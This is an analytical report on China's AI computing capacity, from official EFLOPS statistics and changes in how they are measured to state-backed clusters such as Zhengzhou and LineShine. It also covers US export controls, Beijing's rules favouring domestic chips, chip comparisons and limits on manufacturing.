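Officials state a precision for the 2,185 figure (16-bit) but not for the 788 figure. They put growth in the year to June 2026 at 177 percent, which matches the rise from 788 to 2,185, so they evidently treat 788 as a 16-bit figure too.

In its September 2026 plan for the telecoms sector, MIIT set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS, up from 1,590 in 2025, according to Lianhe Zaobao. To meet it, capacity has to grow about 6.2-fold in five years, or 44 percent a year. That looks easy compared with the 146 percent growth in the year to September 2026. From the September level, 37 percent a year would be enough.

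In absolute terms, the target is more demanding. China added 407 EFLOPS in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter of that year so far. To reach 9,800 EFLOPS, it must add an average of 424 in each of the next 17 quarters. It will also have to replace worn-out machines. If operators retire accelerators after five years, the 1,590 EFLOPS that existed at the end of 2025 will be gone by the end of 2030, and China will have to add about 518 EFLOPS a quarter, 27 percent more than it added in the third quarter of 2026.

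Much of the 146 percent growth also came from one unusual half-year, June to December 2025, when official capacity doubled. In the first nine months of 2026 it grew by 63 percent, a yearly rate of about 92 percent. Some of the jump in late 2025 was surely real, because the number of server racks in use rose from 10.85 million to 13.73 million in the same six months, and newer racks hold more powerful machines. But Gu reported early in 2025 that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had forecast only 1,037 EFLOPS for that year. Part of the growth may have come from officials counting facilities they had previously left out.

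### The jump in early 2025

China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) gives MIIT's figures for the end of 2024 as 280 EFLOPS of total computing capacity, including 90 for AI. Three months later, MIIT reported 748 EFLOPS for AI alone, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). The two AI figures cannot plausibly use the same measure, because China would then have installed 658 EFLOPS in one quarter, more than three times the capacity of xAI's Colossus, and only 40 in the next.

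The numerical precision certainly changed. *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书*, a January 2025 CAICT study of computing capacity, labels the ministry's total for the end of 2023 (230 EFLOPS) as a 32-bit figure, whereas the recent figures are for 16 bits. On AI chips, this change raises the figure by more than the usual factor of two. Nvidia's A100, a common accelerator of the early 2020s, has special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, and these don't work with ordinary 32-bit numbers. The chip does 19.5 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and 312 trillion at 16 bits, sixteen times as many. Other chips gain less. The change in precision could therefore raise the reported capacity of a mixed stock of accelerators eightfold, from 90 to about 750 EFLOPS, even if no machines were added.

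It is harder to establish whether the coverage also changed. CAICT's study includes a second estimate, which adds up the AI servers sold in China over six years and multiplies them by the average speed of each year's models. It puts the total at the end of 2023 at 1.14 million servers with 289 EFLOPS, converted to 32-bit precision. MIIT's count for AI must have been under 76 EFLOPS at that time, because *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* (Liu, 2024) reported just over 76 for June 2024. At the same precision, then, the official count captured about a quarter of what CAICT estimated from sales. The rest may have been in company machine rooms and small sites, or the two counts may have used different averages. Either way, MIIT could have widened its count considerably.

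IDC and Inspur put China's AI capacity in 2024 at 725 EFLOPS, which is close to MIIT's figure for March 2025 and far above 90 EFLOPS. The ministry most likely adopted a measure similar to IDC and Inspur's, counting 16-bit operations and possibly including more facilities.

The National Data Administration seems to have changed its figures for the eight national hubs between March and August 2025. In March it put the hubs at 215.5 EFLOPS, of which 80.8 percent, or 174 EFLOPS, was for AI. By late August its head, Liu Liehong, was putting them at 620 EFLOPS, China Daily reported. The hubs can't have gained 446 EFLOPS in those five months, because the national total rose by only about 30.

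Several published comparisons go wrong because the measure changed. The telecoms newspaper that reported 748 EFLOPS described it as 35 percent of China's total computing power. That would make the total about 2,140 EFLOPS, up from 280 three months earlier. The 35 percent probably comes from the old measure. The Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (August 2025) gave a growth rate that fits IDC's forecast but is inconsistent with a rise from 90 to 788 EFLOPS.

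The change in measure also exaggerates how far China exceeded its targets. The goals in MIIT's 2023 plan work out at 105 EFLOPS for AI in 2025. Officials later reported 1,590, about 15 times as much, but if most of the jump in early 2025 came from the new measure, that equals only about 190–200 EFLOPS on the old one. China probably still met the target comfortably, since it was already ahead at the end of 2024, with 90 EFLOPS against a planned 78 (30 percent of a 260 EFLOPS total).

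The same thing could happen again before 2030 if MIIT switched to 8-bit numbers. It could then report close to twice the capacity without any new machines and reach the 9,800 target much sooner. A fair test of the target has to keep measuring capacity at 16 bits.

### What the total includes

MIIT's 2023 definition covers the processing power of servers in data centres and does not exclude privately owned ones. The national total would be hard to explain without private servers, since CAICT estimated from server sales that internet companies accounted for 52 percent of AI computing. Officials announce the total without dividing it between state and private owners, so it can't be used to calculate the state's share.

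Because the figure is a theoretical maximum, an accelerator counts in full even when it is idle. MIIT's definition has no age limit, so an accelerator from 2020 presumably counts for as long as its server is in use. CAICT's estimate excludes servers after six years to allow roughly for retirement.

Officials directly monitor just over 60 percent of the country's computing capacity, through a trial platform for the national computing network, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*, a Hong Kong summary of a state television report of 9 August 2026. The figures for the rest presumably come from owners' reports or estimates. A separate MIIT platform, which lists capacity for rent, had 362 EFLOPS by the end of September, 14 percent of the national total.

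Two official bodies gave different national totals for the end of June 2026. MIIT reported 2,185 EFLOPS, while Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2.4 million petaflops, or 2,400 EFLOPS, in a speech that the Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. Hu put growth since the end of 2025 at 50.9 percent, which implies the same starting total of 1,590 EFLOPS, whereas MIIT's figure implies growth of 37 percent. The gap of 215 EFLOPS is larger than Colossus's total capacity. The national total is therefore uncertain by at least 10 percent, even before considering numerical precision.

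Hu also said that the eight hubs held nearly 90 percent of AI capacity. Their share was 79 percent in August 2025, based on the 620 EFLOPS for the hubs and the 780 that China Daily (2025) reported for the country. This increase does not show that computing has moved west, as the policy intends, because a new cluster in a Shanghai suburb raises the hubs' share as much as one of the same size in the Gobi desert. Four of the eight hubs are the regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu, and the first three already had most of the machines. According to CAICT, eastern China had 91 percent of the country's computing equipment in 2023.

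Local figures are also hard to combine. Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, had 284 data centres with 65.5 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). That is 4 percent of the national total, although Jiangsu ranked second in a national index of computing power. The low share may be correct, because the index also covers networks and storage. But if Jiangsu still measures some of its machines at 32-bit precision, its real share is higher.

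### How much of the capacity is in large clusters

By the end of 2025 China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards, according to the National Data Administration. This count matters more than total national capacity for anyone who wants to train a large model. The count doesn't distinguish between public and private owners, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance may well own many of the 42.

The 42 clusters had at least 420,000 cards in total. If each card matched an H100, at about 10^15 operations per second, the clusters would provide at least 420 EFLOPS, or 26 percent of the national total at that time. With cards half as fast, which is closer to what Chinese manufacturers offer, the minimum would be 13 percent. To hold most of the country's capacity, the clusters would need to average several times 10,000 cards each. Some probably are that large, but much of China's official AI capacity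 is likely in smaller installations.

The threshold for an ordinary AI computing centre is far lower. CAICT's study counts facilities with more than 500 AI cards, and China had 60 of them at the end of 2023. The country had thus passed MIIT's 2025 goal of 50 centres two years early, but 60 centres with 500 cards each would have only as many cards in total as three clusters of 10,000.

The new telecoms plan shifts the emphasis to cluster size, calling for the "orderly" deployment of clusters with 10,000 and 100,000 cards or more. Pan Helin, an economist who advises MIIT, told the Chinese press that domestic AI servers may remain in short supply throughout the plan period. He recommended building in stages to avoid duplication and idle machines.

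### The Zhengzhou cluster

The largest state-backed AI cluster that officials have described is at the core node of the national supercomputing network in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. It lies outside the eight hubs. The Ministry of Science and Technology guided the network's construction, and the network gives universities, institutes and companies access to computers across the country. Sugon supplies the machines.

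The building block is scaleX, a system Sugon presented in December 2025. *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统* (Li, 2025) describes a cabinet of 640 accelerator cards, cooled by a liquid that boils as it absorbs their heat. Sixteen cabinets, linked by Sugon's own network at 400 gigabits per second, make a cluster of 10,240 cards with a little over 5 EFLOPS. Sugon designed the network to extend to more than 100,000 cards.

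The Zhengzhou node grew quickly:

- In early February 2026 it began trial operation with three scaleX systems, or about 30,700 cards, as Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post.
- On 21 April a cluster of 60,000 cards went into operation, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). State television described this as a doubling in two months, as Chik, in *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in 2 months*, noted.
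- In July Sugon showed the Dawning 8000, "China's first domestically produced 100,000-card AI supercluster", at an exhibition in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).
- On 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, told reporters that 60,000 domestic AI chips were running at the node, Science and Technology Daily reported.
- On 9 August state television reported that the first all-Chinese cluster of 100,000 cards was in operation there, and attributed the news to the NDRC.

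The last two statements were made nine days apart, and both can be traced to the same agency. The simplest explanation is that the spokesman used the April figure while the cluster kept growing. Between early February and 21 April the node added about 30,000 cards, or roughly 400 a day. At that pace it would have had about 100,000 by the end of July. Alternatively, "100,000-card" may refer to the cluster's designed size, with some cards still missing or being tested in August.

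In the television report, an engineer at a national research centre for high-performance computers said that the cluster at its peak can do in one second what all of humanity could do in 200 years of continuous calculation. If eight billion people each do one calculation per second, they do about 5×10^19 in 200 years, which corresponds to a peak of about 50 EFLOPS. A cluster of 100,000 of Sugon's cards has a peak of about 49 EFLOPS, while 60,000 cards have only 29. The engineer was therefore describing a system of 100,000 cards, but the comparison rests on the manufacturer's specifications and doesn't prove that all the cards were running. Until someone publishes a measurement or a second count, 60,000 is the well-supported figure, and 100,000 is plausible but has weaker evidence.

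Even at the larger size, the cluster has about 2 percent of China's official AI capacity, assuming that Sugon states its speed at 16-bit precision. Some officials have claimed much more. In February Cao Zhennan, deputy director of the same research centre, said, according to Huanqiu, that the node alone had a fifth to a quarter of the country's computing power in 2025. The three systems then on trial had about 15 EFLOPS, or 1 percent of the official AI total. Cao may have been comparing the node only with scientific supercomputers, or using the old measure for the country and a 16-bit figure for the node.

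There is reasonable evidence that people use the cluster. By August it supported more than 300 kinds of computing task in 26 fields, including new materials, drug discovery and AI, according to the television report. The wider network had over a million users and had completed 196 million jobs by the end of 2025, but that was before the Zhengzhou node opened, and most of the jobs were small. In February the node's operators launched a programme with AI developers to train large models on the new machines. A leading model trained there from start to finish would be better evidence of what the cluster can do.

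### The state operators and other public clusters

The three state telecoms operators had clusters of up to 10,000 GPUs by mid-2025. China Telecom has large ones in Shanghai and Beijing, and in August 2026 state television reported a new cluster of the 10,000-card class, built with Chinese hardware, in the national hub near Hong Kong. Liu Zhijun, who is responsible for planning the site, said the cluster cuts the time needed to train a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months. This suggests it is about twice as fast as the system used for comparison, which Liu didn't identify.

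China Telecom added 300 AI servers to its Wuhan centre in 2025 and reported 2 EFLOPS of extra capacity. That is 6.7 petaflops per server, or about 0.8 petaflops per card if each server has the usual eight. No accelerator comes near this speed with ordinary 32-bit numbers, so the operator must have measured capacity at 16-bit precision or lower. The total would be 2,400 cards, a small addition compared with the largest clusters.

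China Mobile's scheduling system managed 37.6 EFLOPS in mid-2025, about 5 percent of the national figure for AI computing capacity that June. This total may include ordinary computing and machines the company doesn't own, so it is a loose upper limit on the capacity of its own AI clusters.

*云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践*, an engineering paper, gives the most detailed technical account. It describes a cluster of 18,432 Chinese accelerators, whose owner is not named in the abstract. The engineers set out to solve low availability, immature domestic technology and network bottlenecks, problems that the builders of such clusters rarely discuss in public. They spread traffic across the links to within 10 percent of an even balance and halved the time that a training run needs to resume after a failure. Their claim about what the cluster can train is more modest than those in the press, and more credible.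 In tests, it could train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and they expected it to support models with a trillion in future.

Cities have also sponsored large clusters. Construction of Beijing's public AI computing platform began in September 2023. The platform had 3,500P running by March 2024 and reached 10,000P (10 EFLOPS) about a year later, according to Beijing Daily (2025).

| Cluster | Owner or sponsor | Processors | Size | Power | Evidence of operation |
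|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengzhou core node | National supercomputing network, with machines from Sugon | Sugon accelerators | 60,000 cards, or 100,000 according to state television | About 90–150 MW (estimate) | Jobs in 26 fields, August 2026 |
| China Telecom, Greater Bay Area | China Telecom | Chinese accelerators | 10,000-card class | About 15 MW (estimate) | State television, August 2026 |
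| Cluster in the engineering paper | Not named | Chinese accelerators | 18,432 cards | About 28 MW (estimate) | Published test results |
| Beijing public AI platform | Public platform in Beijing | Not named | 10 EFLOPS | About 15 MW (estimate) | City newspaper, March 2025 |
| LineShine, Shenzhen | National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and partners | Chinese CPUs | 45,360 processors | 42 MW | Measured benchmarks, June 2026 |

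The power estimates assume that each card uses 1.5 kilowatts, as at Colossus, and that the Beijing platform has one card per petaflop. Chinese cards may use more or less power.

The western hubs report totals for whole cities rather than for single clusters. Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, had more than 125,000P (125 EFLOPS) by June 2026, 96 percent of it for AI, according to *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*. That is far more than Zhengzhou, but it is the sum of many data centres, including those of private companies. Qingyang, in Gansu, had over 50 EFLOPS in mid-2025. A single centre still under construction there is planned to provide another 108 EFLOPS from about 8,800 racks, according to a review of the economy by Sun (2026). If it is finished as planned, it will have more than twice the capacity of Sugon's 100,000 cards.

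### LineShine

China's most thoroughly documented state computing system is LineShine, a supercomputer without accelerators at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. It ranked first in the June 2026 TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It was the first Chinese system to do so in nine years, according to the Guangdong High Performance Computing Society's *重磅登顶全球 TOP500！学会副理事长卢宇彤教授领衔“灵晟”超算刷新世界算力纪录* (2026).

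*Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, by the American computer scientist Dongarra (2026), describes a machine with 22,680 nodes and two processors per node. Each processor is a CPU with 304 cores, and every core has multiplication circuits like those of an accelerator, so data doesn't have to move back and forth between a CPU and a separate chip. The report doesn't name the processors' manufacturer or the manufacturing process.

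The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which matter very little for training AI models. LineShine reached 2.198 EFLOPS on this test, about 80 percent of its theoretical peak. Its 16-bit peak is 11 EFLOPS, and it reached 7.92 on a test that combines 16-bit arithmetic with more exact corrections. On another test, which depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, it reached about 0.02 EFLOPS, 1 percent of its TOP500 result, though it still did better than the other leading supercomputers that Dongarra lists. Peak figures are therefore a poor guide to how a machine will perform on a particular job.

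LineShine, the world's top-ranked supercomputer, is medium-sized for AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns that a place in such rankings doesn't show that a system is suitable for training models. It lists a Japanese public system, ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 Nvidia chips and a 16-bit peak of 6.22 EFLOPS. LineShine's peak is less than twice that. LineShine also uses 3.8 megawatts per EFLOPS at 16 bits, compared with 1.5 at Colossus, so a company training language models on it would pay about two and a half times as much for electricity at the same peak speed. Each LineShine processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory, so just holding a model with a trillion parameters would take 63 of them, compared with 25 H100s.

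LineShine is better suited to research that combines simulation with AI. One team used it to screen ten trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. An AI model proposed candidates that chemists could make, while slower physical simulations checked and corrected its predictions. Another team used a weather model, partly built with AI, to run more than 10,000 parallel forecasts of the next 30 days in two hours. Work like this needs 64-bit and 16-bit arithmetic in the same machine, and a cluster designed only for chatbots would do it badly.

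## Whose chips go into the clusters, and can China make enough of them?

The newest state-backed clusters, such as those in Zhengzhou and near Hong Kong, run on Chinese AI chips. The United States restricts sales of the best foreign chips to China, and the Chinese government has held back imports of weaker ones that the United States would allow. Chinese chips are slower, so builders join more of them together. China's factories probably can't yet make enough to meet the government's 2030 target.

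### What the United States allows

American export controls reached China's supercomputing centres before its AI companies. In April 2021 the US government added the national centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with three chip designers, to its Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021). The government said they supported China's armed forces or weapons programmes. Exporters need a licence to send them anything that falls under US export rules, and officials normally refuse. Huawei and Sugon, which build many of the state's AI machines, had been on the list since 2019.

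In October 2022 the United States began to control exports of advanced chips to China based on the chips' performance, regardless of the buyer. A year later it tightened the limits because Nvidia had designed products to fall just below them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains that it also began to require licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres were. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied.

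The rules measure a chip by its "total processing performance", which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so it scores about 15,800. At 8 bits it is twice as fast, so the score stays the same. This measure therefore avoids the ambiguity over precision in China's EFLOPS totals.

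Nvidia's H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market, scores only about 2,400. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration nevertheless stopped its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. A builder who had planned a cluster around the H20 would have lost the supply for those three months.

Since January 2026 American officials have considered applications to export the H200 and weaker chips to China case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a ceiling of 21,000 for processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's newer B200 has a processing performance of about 36,000, so it does not qualify. Sellers may send China and Macao at most half as many units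 of a chip as they ship to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must prevent military users and unauthorised remote customers from using the chips.

Washington licensed far more chips than China received. It approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import a first batch in August, but that most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That allowance was apparently up to 100,000 chips per company.

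On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200, but did not say why or for how long. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China in the previous quarter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

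These figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 per chip, sales of $2.4 billion would cover 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia's distributors may own much of the stock, or the Reuters figure may be too high. If the Reuters figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong could supply about 590 EFLOPS at 16 bits, nearly a quarter of China's official AI capacity in September 2026.

Private companies have had other ways to get foreign computing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia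 chips into China, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

The US restricted both routes in November. A rule of 16 November limits chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A week later the US blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*.

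Renting computing power abroad was never much help to the state-backed clusters, which are meant to supply it inside China. But if private companies can no longer rent abroad, they will compete harder for Chinese chips and may become more interested in renting from public clusters.

### What Beijing requires

Several Chinese measures favour domestic chips, but the strictest are known only from press reports.

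| Measure | Evidence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT's telecoms plan, September 2026 | Published plan | Calls for more work to adapt computing systems to Chinese chips |
| "First sets" policy in the guidelines of October 2026 | Published guidelines | Supports early purchases of new Chinese equipment of all kinds |
| Security assessment, May 2026 | Official assessment, reported by Bloomberg | Clears nine types of Chinese AI chip for wider use in sensitive sectors |
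| Limits on H200 imports, 2026 | Nvidia's filing to US regulators and press reports | Lets companies import small batches |
| Ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres, 2025 | Press report from unnamed sources | Requires Chinese chips in new projects |
| At least 80 percent Chinese technology, June 2026 | Press report on an early draft | Reserves most of the planned national network for Chinese suppliers |

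In November 2025 Reuters reported that regulators had told new data centre projects with any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide case by case on those further along. Authorities did not publish the instruction. It would cover many private data centres if vouchers for their customers counted as state money, but would exempt most of them if only direct investment did.

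The chips that passed the assessment in May 2026 include products from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads. Approval makes them easier to sell to buyers with high security requirements, but it doesn't oblige anyone to buy them or show that they are fast. According to Lianhe Zaobao, MIIT's plan calls for adaptation to Chinese chips, but the newspaper mentions no quota.

The 80 percent aim comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who described it as a share of "technology such as AI chips". They didn't say how officials would calculate it. If officials counted cards, a cluster with 80 Chinese cards of 500 trillion operations per second each and 20 H200s would comply, although the H200s would supply a third of its computing power. If they measured spending and included cables, cooling and power equipment, most of which China makes, a builder could spend more than 20 percent of its chip budget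 abroad.

The aim is also looser than the reported 2025 ban on any foreign chips in new state-funded projects. Officials may have relaxed their position, or the remaining 20 percent may be for foreign components other than AI chips. Until they publish a rule, it is safer to treat the 80 percent figure as an intention.

Nvidia's disclosure is better evidence that the Chinese government intervenes in purchases. In August 2026 the company told US regulators that the government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Beijing meanwhile continued to condemn the American controls. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* reported that a foreign ministry spokesman was asked on 23 November whether China was negotiating to buy the less advanced chips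 that Trump was willing to sell. The spokesman said only that China's position on the controls was already clear.

### How the chips compare

Huawei's main accelerator in 2025 is the Ascend 910C, and the company has announced the 950DT for late 2026. The figures below are manufacturers' specifications, except where marked. They exclude the gain from skipping zeros, which doubles the speeds in some Nvidia brochures.

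| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Link to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 400 W | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | About 2,250 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,000 W | 1.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | About 4,000 | 288 GB | About 22 TB/s | About 1,800–2,300 W (press reports) | 3.6 TB/s |
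| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 800 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | About 1,460 W with its share of the system (estimate) | 0.8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | About 500 (half its 8-bit speed) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | Not in Huawei's 2025 roadmap | 2 TB/s |

The 910C has about four-fifths of the H200's arithmetic speed and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. It has a fifth of the speed and about a seventh of the bandwidth of Rubin, Nvidia's leading generation in 2026. The 950DT has better links and somewhat faster memory than the 910C but probably does less arithmetic at 16 bits, since Huawei designed it for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Sugon's cards perform about 490 trillion operations per second, roughly half as many as an H200.

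Memory bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic speed when running finished models. To produce each token of an answer, a chip has to read its part of the model from memory. If that part takes up 80 gigabytes and the chip serves one user at a time, the minimum time per token is 25 milliseconds on a 910C, 20 on an H20, 17 on an H200 and under 4 on Rubin. The H20 is therefore faster than the 910C at this task, despite having less than a fifth of the 910C's arithmetic speed. This is why the American rules limit memory bandwidth as well as processing performance.

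### Joining weaker chips together

Huawei and Sugon try to make up for slower chips with systems known as supernodes. In an ordinary data centre, fast links connect only the cards inside one server, usually eight, and data for a card in another server passes through a slower network. In a supernode, fast links directly connect several hundred or even thousands of cards, so developers can split a large model across more of them without long waits. Zhou Tao of Lenovo, which sells such systems, told China Daily that the company's supernode was over 30 percent more efficient than traditional servers.

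Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, connects 384 of its 910C chips by optical fibre. The research firm SemiAnalysis put its speed at about 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision, compared with 180 for Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system is faster but needs more than five times as many chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that it drew 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's 145, so Huawei's uses 2.3 times as much energy for the same amount of arithmetic.

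That extra electricity is affordable in China. A CloudMatrix at full load uses about 2.8 million kilowatt-hours a year more than Nvidia racks of the same total speed. At Inner Mongolia's price of 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, this costs 920,000 yuan ($135,000) a year, or about $350 per chip, which is little compared with the price of the chip itself. The extra power use matters more where the grid connection is the limit, because a site with 100 megawatts can hold less than half as much computing capacity as it could with Nvidia racks.

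The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026, takes the same approach much further. It has 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and covers about 1,000 square metres. It should reach about 4,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision, roughly the same as 14 of Nvidia's Rubin racks. Sugon's much denser 640-card cabinet supplies about 310 petaflops, slightly more than the whole CloudMatrix, but its liquid cooling makes repairs more complicated than with air cooling.

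A cluster with more parts also fails more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If each interruption stops training for 15 minutes, the run loses 8 percent of its time. With twice as many equally reliable chips, interruptions come every hour and a half, and the loss rises to 16 percent. The builders of the 18,432-card Chinese cluster reduced such losses by halving the time needed to resume training. CloudMatrix contains 6,912 optical modules, about 18 per chip, whereas Nvidia connects the chips in its rack with copper cables, which fail less often.

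Software takes the most skilled work. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and each Chinese manufacturer has its own replacement. A program adapted to Huawei's chips may need more work to run well on Sugon's. Gao Linli, a senior vice-president of the chipmaker Moore Threads, told China Daily that asking developers to learn different tools for each vendor costs too much, and that one set of code should run on all Chinese hardware.

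For the same reason, the national computing network can't simply move a job to whichever cluster has room. Lenovo sells servers that accept several kinds of processor, so engineers don't have to design a new machine for each one, but each program still has to suit the chip it runs on.

Developers can train large models on Chinese hardware. In 2025 Huawei described training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. But Huawei knows these chips better than any customer does. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia after persistent technical problems, using Huawei's chips only for inference. DeepSeek's experience is more relevant to a public cluster open to many small firms, since few of those firms will have better engineers.

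### Factories and memory

Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips on production lines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest details. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the necessary machines, and export controls keep it from selling them to China. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer of advanced chips, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several exposures. Each additional exposure takes time and can introduce a fault.

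The result is a lower yield, meaning that a smaller share of the chips work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield for Ascend chips had risen to about 40 percent from 20 percent a year before. The 910C contains two large pieces of silicon, so at a 40 percent yield, a hundred pieces supply at most 20 finished chips. An 80 percent yield would double that without new machines. Improving yield is one of the quickest ways to raise output, but it depends more on the factory's engineers than on government orders. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead, according to The Korea Times.

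Memory may be an even tighter limit. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed next to the processor. South Korean and American companies make most of it, and the US government restricted sales to China in December 2024. Huawei had stockpiled some before then. CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, has been developing its own version, and Huawei announced in September 2025 that its 950 series would use memory it had designed itself.

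Production estimates differ widely, and the best-known ones date from 2025:

| Year | Estimate | Source | Main limit it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At most 200,000 Huawei AI chips | Jeffrey Kessler, head of US export controls, to Congress in June 2025 | Chinese manufacturing |
| 2025 | About 800,000 Ascend chips | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Stocks of foreign silicon and memory |
| 2026 | About 600,000 of the 910C | Huawei's plan, according to press reports in September 2025 | Huawei's own target |
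| 2026 | 250,000–300,000 of the 910C | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Memory from CXMT alone |

Much of the fourfold gap between the 2025 estimates comes from a stockpile. SemiAnalysis concluded that Huawei could still draw on silicon that TSMC had made for intermediaries before the authorities discovered the trade. Kessler's figure better reflects what Chinese factories can make, though he had an interest in showing that the export controls worked. The distinction matters for later years because the stockpile won't add to supply once Huawei has used it up.

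To meet its official 2030 target while replacing old machines, China would need to add about 518 EFLOPS of computing power a quarter, or 650,000 chips as fast as the 910C. That is 2.6 million chips a year, more than four times Huawei's reported plan for 2026. At eight memory stacks per chip, they would require about 21 million stacks a year, but SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million in 2026.

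Other Chinese manufacturers will supply part of this, imports may supply some, and newer chips should deliver more computing power per memory stack. The estimates may also be out of date. China's official capacity grew by about 1,000 EFLOPS in the first nine months of 2026, twice what 600,000 of Huawei's chips could add in a full year. Much of the increase must therefore come from other manufacturers, foreign chips or a broader definition of what counts as capacity. Even so, China would need to produce far more memory to reach the target mainly with its own chips. Pan Helin, the MIIT adviser who expects a shortage of Chinese servers, also acknowledges that they perform worse than the leading foreign ones.

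Small public centres make the shortage worse. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China pointed out in DigiChina's forum that scattered data centres compete for the same limited supply of AI chips and use them less efficiently than the large cloud companies. A city that buys 1,000 cards for a half-used centre may be taking them from a company that would have used them fully.

### Do guaranteed orders build an industry?

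Chinese chipmakers struggled to find a first customer when Chinese companies could buy Nvidia chips freely and had little reason to try anything else. The case for state orders was reasonable then. In 2026 the chipmakers' problem was meeting demand. Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of Moore Threads, told China Daily that computing power was in short supply. When factories already sell all they can make, another order mostly affects who gets the chips, not how many are made.

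Orders can still help over a longer period. A memory factory takes years to build, and investors are more willing to pay for one if they expect buyers to remain after American policy changes. Chinese chip companies have also been raising money from investors. Paul Triolo noted in DigiChina's forum that the recent wave of share offerings included Biren, Moore Threads, Iluvatar and Enflame.

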